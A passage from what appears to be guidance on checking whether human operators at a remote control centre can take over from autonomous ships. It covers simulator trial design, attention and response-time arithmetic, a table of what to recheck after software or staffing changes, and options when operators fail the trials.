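The trials also need to surprise the operators and be reasonably independent of each other. Thirty different operators would be ideal, but a small centre may employ only ten, and they would soon learn to look for hidden boats. The centre could spread the trials over a year of ordinary simulator training, or several centres with the same system and staffing could pool their results.

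Sometimes arithmetic can refute the claim before anybody enters a simulator. Suppose the operator looks at each of the three ships in turn for 30 seconds. If a boat appears near one of them at a random moment, there is a one-in-three chance that the operator is looking at another ship and won't return to this one for more than 30 seconds. Even an operator who never overlooks anything on the screen would therefore notice only two boats in three within 30 seconds. Looking at each ship for 10 seconds would solve this in theory, but hardly anyone could keep that up through a night shift.

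The time criterion is also a problem. Under the earlier assumptions, an operator busy with another ship needs 110 seconds to order the turn, and so fails the criterion however good the display and controls are.

### What to recheck after a change

A pass applies to the software and staffing that the owner tested. The owner need not repeat everything after a change that affects only a few parts of the argument.

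| Part | After a software update | After a change in staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Repeat if sensors, camera views or alarm limits change | Repeat for more ships, longer watches or a new night rota |
| Understanding | Repeat if plans, labels or explanations change | Test operators who are new to the system |
| Time | Repeat if alarms may sound earlier or later | Repeat if operators get more ships or other duties |
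| Authority | Check who can take control and how it moves between desks | Repeat the drill with new captains, supervisors or contractors |
| Working controls | Repeat every time, including after updates to the data link | Check any new desk, and let new operators practise on it |
| Workload | Repeat if the software may ask for help more or less often | Repeat for any added ship or lost colleague |

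An update can weaken oversight even if it improves the software. Suppose a supplier reduces false alarms by making the system track each object for another 20 seconds before it raises an alert. Operators' workload will fall, and they will probably welcome the change. But in the head-on example, it also cuts their time to respond from 90 seconds to 70. That is still enough for an operator who needs 50 seconds, but one who needs 80 would have passed before the update and would now fail.

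The Code would catch some of these changes, because it calls for a review of the concept of operations after changes to hardware, software, operations or management, and for extra surveys after major modifications. But the people who install a 20-second delay may not see it as a major modification. The owner should therefore list the assumptions the argument depends on, such as when the alarm sounds and how many ships each operator oversees, and require the supplier and the centre's manager to report when any of these change.

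If the operator fails the takeover trials, the owner can assign fewer ships to each operator, add a sensor that does not share the software's blind spots, or keep the ships out of waters with small boats. The remaining option is to stop relying on the operator when the software gives no alarm. In the invented example from the risk calculation, leaving the operator out would raise the estimated accident rate from one every 100 years to one every 10, and the owner would have to make the automation ten times more reliable to restore the original rate.
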